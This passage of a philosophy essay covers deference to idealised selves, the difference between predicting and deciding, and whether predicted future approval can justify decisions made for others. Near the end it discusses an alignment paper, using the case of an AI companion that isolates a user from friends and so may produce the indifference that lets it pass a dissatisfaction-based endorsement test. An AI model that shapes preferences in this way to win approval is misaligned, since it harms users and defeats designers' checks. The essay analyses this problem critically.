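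How much a person should defer depends partly on what she could lose. If she has no firm convictions about a question, she loses little by waiting. Gloor thinks it reasonable for her to defer if she has tried to form a view and failed, or suspects that she is missing important options. A worse reason is that all the answers feel a little arbitrary and she hopes this feeling will pass, because it may never pass unless she gets used to forming her own views. A person who already cares deeply about something could lose that commitment by deferring to a procedure she barely understands. She may want to protect it from further reflection, but Gloor thinks the belief that she cannot be wrong about her values without objective moral facts is a bad reason to do so.

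### Predicting one's own choices

*Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper by Hieronymi (2026), explains why a prediction cannot replace a decision. A tennis player might predict that he will lose a match, or he might decide to lose it. Either way he expects to lose, but for different kinds of reason. His prediction rests on evidence, such as his opponent's serve, that a bookmaker could also use. To decide to lose, he needs a reason in favour of losing, such as a bribe. Evidence that he will lose, however strong, does not amount to a decision to lose.

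Some philosophers infer that a person has to set aside predictions about her choice while she makes it. Hieronymi rejects this by describing *happy cases*, in which people predict that they will do what they also have good reason to do. Suppose a woman is thinking of adopting a child. Her best friend is sure she will, and she believes her friend. She has not decided, because she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she does not need to forget the prediction, and she will probably be impressed by how well her friend knows her.

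The distinction between the two questions applies fully to idealised selves. The donor can learn from evidence which charity her idealised self would choose, but she still has to decide which one to support. The prediction can be one of her reasons, just as the friend's confidence might encourage the woman to adopt. But the woman will eventually face the decision herself and find out whether the reasons convince her, whereas the donor may give to the animal charity because of a prediction and never learn the reasons that would have moved her idealised self. Like someone taking advice, she needs grounds for thinking that those reasons are good as well as that the prediction is correct.

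Hieronymi also distinguishes what is certain from what a person cannot affect. If someone has a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness and can do nothing to change that risk, she should plan around it, even though the outcome is uncertain. The woman may be certain that she will adopt, but the adoption still depends on her decision, so it would be silly for her to wait for it to happen.

Whether the donor can affect her idealised self's conclusion depends on Gloor's question of whether idealised values are discovered or partly chosen. If hers are there to discover, nothing she decides today will change them, and she can treat them as fixed, like a gene. If they are partly chosen, a commitment she makes today may become one of the convictions her reflection would start from, and she would then be wrong to treat the conclusion as already settled.

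White discusses people who predict that they will behave badly. In one example, it would be best for a woman to phone her mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but she knows from experience that she will probably say something cruel on the phone, so she sends an email. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that a person evades a choice that is up to her if she consults the evidence about what she will do. White replies that the woman can doubt that a resolution made now would hold during the call and still accept that she would be responsible for what she said.

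However, White thinks such predictions can become excuses. Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. White proposes an *anti-opportunism constraint* to rule this out. If a person expects to fall short of the best course of action, she may choose the second best, but only for reasons that do not compete with the best course. The woman's wish to spare her mother's feelings supports both a kind phone call and an email. Pierre's wish to be popular conflicts with loyalty, which would override that wish if he were a better friend. Expecting to be disloyal does not make popularity a good reason to tell the secret. In Hieronymi's slightly different version, Pierre should choose a second-best plan guided by the reasons he would want to act on if he could rely on himself.

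White's advice about managing oneself does not carry over directly, because an idealised self is hypothetical and will never act, but it applies to real people who reflect. If the altruist plans to spend a year reading philosophy and knows that elegant writing persuades her too easily, she can ask a sceptical friend to read the same books.

White's constraint on excuses only partly carries over to idealised reflection. Suppose the altruist predicts that reflection would turn her into an egoist, and she keeps the money she would have donated this year because she would end up keeping it anyway. She is reasoning like Pierre if the change would corrupt her, but deferring to a better judge if it would be an insight. She cannot use the constraint to determine which is true, because it assumes she already knows the best course of action, which is what she was consulting her idealised self to find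 out.

### Approval that the decision itself produces

People also appeal to future attitudes when they decide for others. A parent makes a child practise the piano and says she will be glad one day. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, calls the principle behind this *Predictive Glad*:

If I can predict that you will be glad I did something, then doing it is a morally permissible way to treat you.

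The conclusion is only that the child would have no decisive moral complaint. The parent might still have better uses for the money. Howard then strengthens the principle by requiring that the child's gladness be reasonable and well informed, and that the child endorse the decision rather than just welcome the result. A child whose father quadruples her college fund on slot machines may enjoy the money and still think he should never have gambled with it.

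The principle has some appeal because children often cannot judge a decision when it is made, and adults disagree about what is good for them. Asking what this child will come to think therefore seems respectful. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a kind of bet that children will later see the wisdom of the restrictions.

Howard tests the principle on a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns said on television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. If the father had been a happy clown whose own father had done the same to him, he could have predicted his son's gratitude quite accurately, but he would still have had no right to break the boy's legs.

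John Rawls had raised a similar problem using the example of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. Afterwards the patient approves of both her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought this approval irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. The only explanation the psychiatrist can give for why the patient will be glad is that he will have treated her.

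Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the approval too quickly. Everyone's values have causes, and parents shape their children's values all the time without asking permission. Approval that the treatment simply implants justifies nothing. But if the patient developed new values over several years and could defend them without mentioning the treatment, her approval could count for something. This seems right, though it does not rule out the clown's gratitude, since he could presumably give many reasons to value making people laugh.

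Howard's main objection is that the father considers only the future in which he breaks his son's legs. Future attitudes can help to justify a decision only if we look at all the relevant futures, including those in which the parent decides differently. Here is how the comparison might turn out in three cases:

| Decision | If the parent goes ahead | If the parent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Piano lessons | The child is glad | The child wishes she had learned |
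| Cochlear implant for a deaf baby | The child is glad to hear | The child is glad to belong to the Deaf community |
| Breaking a son's legs | The son is grateful | The son is horrified by the idea |

The comparison supports the piano lessons and shows the problem with the clown's gratitude, which he feels only in the future where his father has injured him. With the implant, the child endorses whichever choice the parents made, so the parents need another way to decide. Howard finds that decision hard and does not think either choice is obviously wrong.

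Comparing futures by the person's later approval also fails if the person is dead in one of them. If the historian's daughter accepts antibiotics for him, he may be glad of another summer in the garden, but if she refuses them, he may die and be unable to judge her choice. Counting later approval would therefore favour treatment whenever the patient might enjoy surviving, even if he had been certain for forty years that he did not want treatment.

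### Why accuracy does not help

More accurate predictions of a patient's approval would not help a guardian choose a treatment if the treatment makes patients approve whether or not it was good for them. Suppose the guardian thinks there is an even chance that a treatment would be good for the patient. If 90% of patients approve afterwards when such a treatment was good for them, and 30% when it was bad, then learning that this patient would approve raises the probability that it is good for her from 50% to 75%. But if the treatment itself makes 95% of patients approve, whether it was good for them or not, then the probability stays at 50%, even if a perfect predictor makes the guardian certain that she would approve.

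This calculation assumes that "good for her" means something other than "what she will approve of". An idealising subjectivist can say that "good for her" means what her idealised self would want for her. But then the guardian first has to decide whether the treatment belongs in the idealisation procedure, as with the donor's month of farm work.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, face a version of this problem in designing AI systems. They argue that such systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. One of their requirements is *reflective endorsement*, which they express as a limit on later dissatisfaction:

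D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of a person's interaction with the system, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

The result depends on when the interaction ends. Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion every evening, and the limit on her dissatisfaction is 0.3. After a month her dissatisfaction is 0.1. After a year she has lost touch with her friends and regrets it, and the figure is 0.6. After ten years she no longer misses them, and it has fallen to 0.2. The companion passes after a month, fails after a year and passes after ten, although it has behaved the same way throughout. It may also have helped cause the indifference that lets it pass after ten years.

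Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, so they do not rely on this requirement alone. They describe earlier work in which Carroll and colleagues showed that existing methods favour a person's preferences at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, while recommender systems favour what engages her now. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction, judged by every preference she might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing. It would help parents even less, because their inaction also shapes what their children come to want.

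To distinguish legitimate influence from manufactured approval, we have to ask how the approval came about and whether the person could have withheld it. Piano pupils can come to hate the piano, and many do, so the gratitude of those who love it is some evidence that the lessons were good for them. Rawls's patient could not have come to regret her treatment if it worked as intended, so her approval does not provide the same evidence. It also matters whether a person would still approve if she knew exactly how she had been influenced, and whether she can defend her new values with reasons that do not depend on her having changed.

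These tests do not settle every case. Readers of the novel that turns altruists into egoists might be able to defend the reasons it gives, and might still approve of the book after learning how it works. An altruist who knew this in advance would still have to judge whether those reasons are good.
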